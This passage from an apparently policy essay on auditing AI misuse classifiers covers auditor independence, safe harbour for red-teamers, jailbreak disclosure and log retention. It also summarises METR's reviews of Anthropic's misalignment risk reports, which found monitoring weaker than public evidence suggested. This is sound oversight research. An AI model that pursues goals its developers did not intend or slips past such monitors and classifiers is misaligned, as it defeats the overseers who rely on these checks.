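A first-level auditor can switch the classifiers on and off, which is enough to measure recall on a secret set of requests and to find a model that relies entirely on its classifiers, as the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra did. A first-level audit would probably not have uncovered the contractor chats, because the auditor studies one system and takes most company statements at face value. A second-level auditor reads a sample of the logs and checks that the system under test is the one users get. This might have uncovered the chats, but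 only if the sample included contractors.

Brundage and colleagues warn about "configuration drift", in which a company changes a filter threshold or swaps in a new classifier and the audit no longer describes the product. They want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them changes. For a misuse classifier, the conditions would include the versions of the underlying model and the classifier, the classifier's threshold, and the products it protects, because the name "Fable 5" alone would not identify the configuration that was audited.

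The rules on independence mostly come from financial auditing. The lead auditor should own no shares in the developer, and the fee should not depend on the findings. Auditors should wait before taking a job at a company they have audited, and former employees should wait before auditing the company they left. These rules are harder to follow in AI because few people have the skills and many of them own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would let some of those people do narrow technical work if they disclosed their holdings. They also want a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

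Testing a classifier looks like attacking it, so independent researchers can lose their accounts or receive legal threats. A "safe harbour" would protect them from both if they followed set rules, reported flaws responsibly and did not misuse what they found. Brundage and colleagues oppose blanket immunity and warn against arrangements in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. Requiring researchers to register with the developer in advance would prevent attackers from claiming to be researchers after being caught. But the developer could then treat registered accounts differently, so researchers might register with a regulator instead.

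Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science, because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This objection is weaker for misuse, because an auditor can check in a day whether a classifier catches 95 per cent of a given set of requests. An auditor can't check in a day whether a company's safeguards keep the risk of a pandemic low, so an audit report should separate the two kinds of claim.

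### What METR found at Anthropic

A recent review shows what outside scrutiny can add, although it concerned misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that this risk was low. The reviewers wrote it for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

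Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

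Reviewers of misuse safeguards should also ask why the risk is low. A service may have little serious misuse because its classifier works, or because few capable attackers have tried. Only the first reason would keep misuse low if more attackers arrived. The finding about monitoring applies here too, since a regulator that reads only a developer's public summary may get too favourable a picture. But reviewers of misuse safeguards can attack the classifier and count what gets through, so a review based only on the developer's report would miss the best evidence available.

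METR's reviews have had some effect on Anthropic. After criticising part of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, with much deeper access, METR came closer to open disagreement with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

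The drawback of the deeper access was that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. This is a good minimum term for any audit of misuse safeguards, because it lets readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

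Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access", and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. The month before, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. But METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public, which is evidence against the harshest version of this charge. Gyges' strongest point is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. In the bank regulators' terms, METR has expertise but lacks secure standing, which only a law or a binding contract could provide.

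### Secrecy and privacy

Publishing everything about a classifier would help attackers, but a developer that publishes nothing can hide a weak classifier. Developers should decide what to publish by how much each detail would help an attacker. Error rates, the number of requests tested, the date and the products covered would help little, so developers should publish them. Working jailbreaks, exact policy wording and the classifier's live scores could help a great deal, so developers should share them only with auditors and regulators. The British testers who broke GPT-5.6's safeguards could read the exact policy and watch each verdict, and both probably saved them time.

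Deciding whether to publish a repaired jailbreak is harder. Publication lets others check the repair and test their own systems, but the jailbreak may still work on another company's model. The developer could warn its competitors privately and publish later. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for audits, in which the company's board, and sometimes regulators, receive the full report while the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. A company should record whether each redaction protects the public or its own commercial position, so that an auditor can challenge commercial redactions more strongly.

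Keeping logs conflicts with users' privacy. Keeping only a small random sample would protect most users, but reviewers would learn almost nothing about misses from it, because in the previous section's example they had to read about 2 million conversations to find one miss.

Keeping every conversation for a short time is more useful. When somebody reports a new jailbreak, the developer can run the repaired classifier over the past 30 days of conversations and find the accounts that used the jailbreak. Software would do the search, and people would read only the newly flagged conversations. But the developer would also hold a month of medical questions, legal problems and private confessions that a thief or a court order could expose. A fixed deletion date, a log of every employee who opens a conversation, and a ban on using the text for other purposes would reduce that risk. Auditors can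 often work inside the developer's secure systems without taking copies. For most harmless conversations, the developer could keep the classifier's score and version number for years after deleting the text.

### An evidence file

A regulator could ask each developer to maintain one file per classifier, with these parts:

| Part | What it should contain | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | What the classifier should block and allow, with borderline examples and past versions | Public summary; full text to auditors |
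| Threshold choices | Each threshold, the alternatives tested, the reasons and who decided | Auditors and regulator |
| Test results | Recall and false positives by subject, with sample sizes and confidence bounds | Public |
| Change log | Every change to the model, app or classifier, and the tests run afterwards | Auditors and regulator |
| Alert handling | Number of flags, share that people reviewed, delays, bans and successful appeals | Public totals; details to auditors |
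| Incidents | Bypasses and gaps in coverage, with the dates they began, came to light and ended | Regulator at once; public after repair |
| Independent tests | Who tested, with what access and for how long, and how the developer responded | Public summary; full report to regulator |
| Sign-off | A named officer's statement on whether the safeguard is adequate | Public |

A developer needs to keep old versions of its policy because what the policy prohibits changes over time. Anthropic writes that a biology classifier has to learn which topics are in scope, and that tuning one takes time and repeated attempts. Without the version in force when an answer was given, nobody could later tell whether the classifier missed a prohibited answer or the policy deliberately allowed it.

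A threshold entry can be short. In the first section's example, the company would record how many more harmful and harmless requests the classifier blocked at 0.5 than at 0.8, and why it chose 0.5 for biology but kept 0.8 for coding. If a harmful coding request later got through, a court could judge the decision on what the company knew at the time.

After every change it logs, the developer should rerun a fixed set of requests through the live product, using the kinds of account real users have. This would catch a disconnected control like the one TradeStation failed to notice for almost a year. The incident record should give the dates on which each fault began, was found and was fixed. The delay before discovery is often more revealing than the repair time, because a long delay points to poor monitoring even if the repair was quick.

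The officer who signs should be senior enough to delay a release, so that the company can't pick someone with no power to refuse. The statement should cover what the officer reviewed and believes to be true, as New York's Part 504 certificates do, because nobody can honestly certify that no jailbreak exists. It should also list each known weakness, the temporary controls for it and the date by which the developer expects to fix it. A new signature would be due after any major change. If the officer refuses to sign, the regulator should be told the same day.
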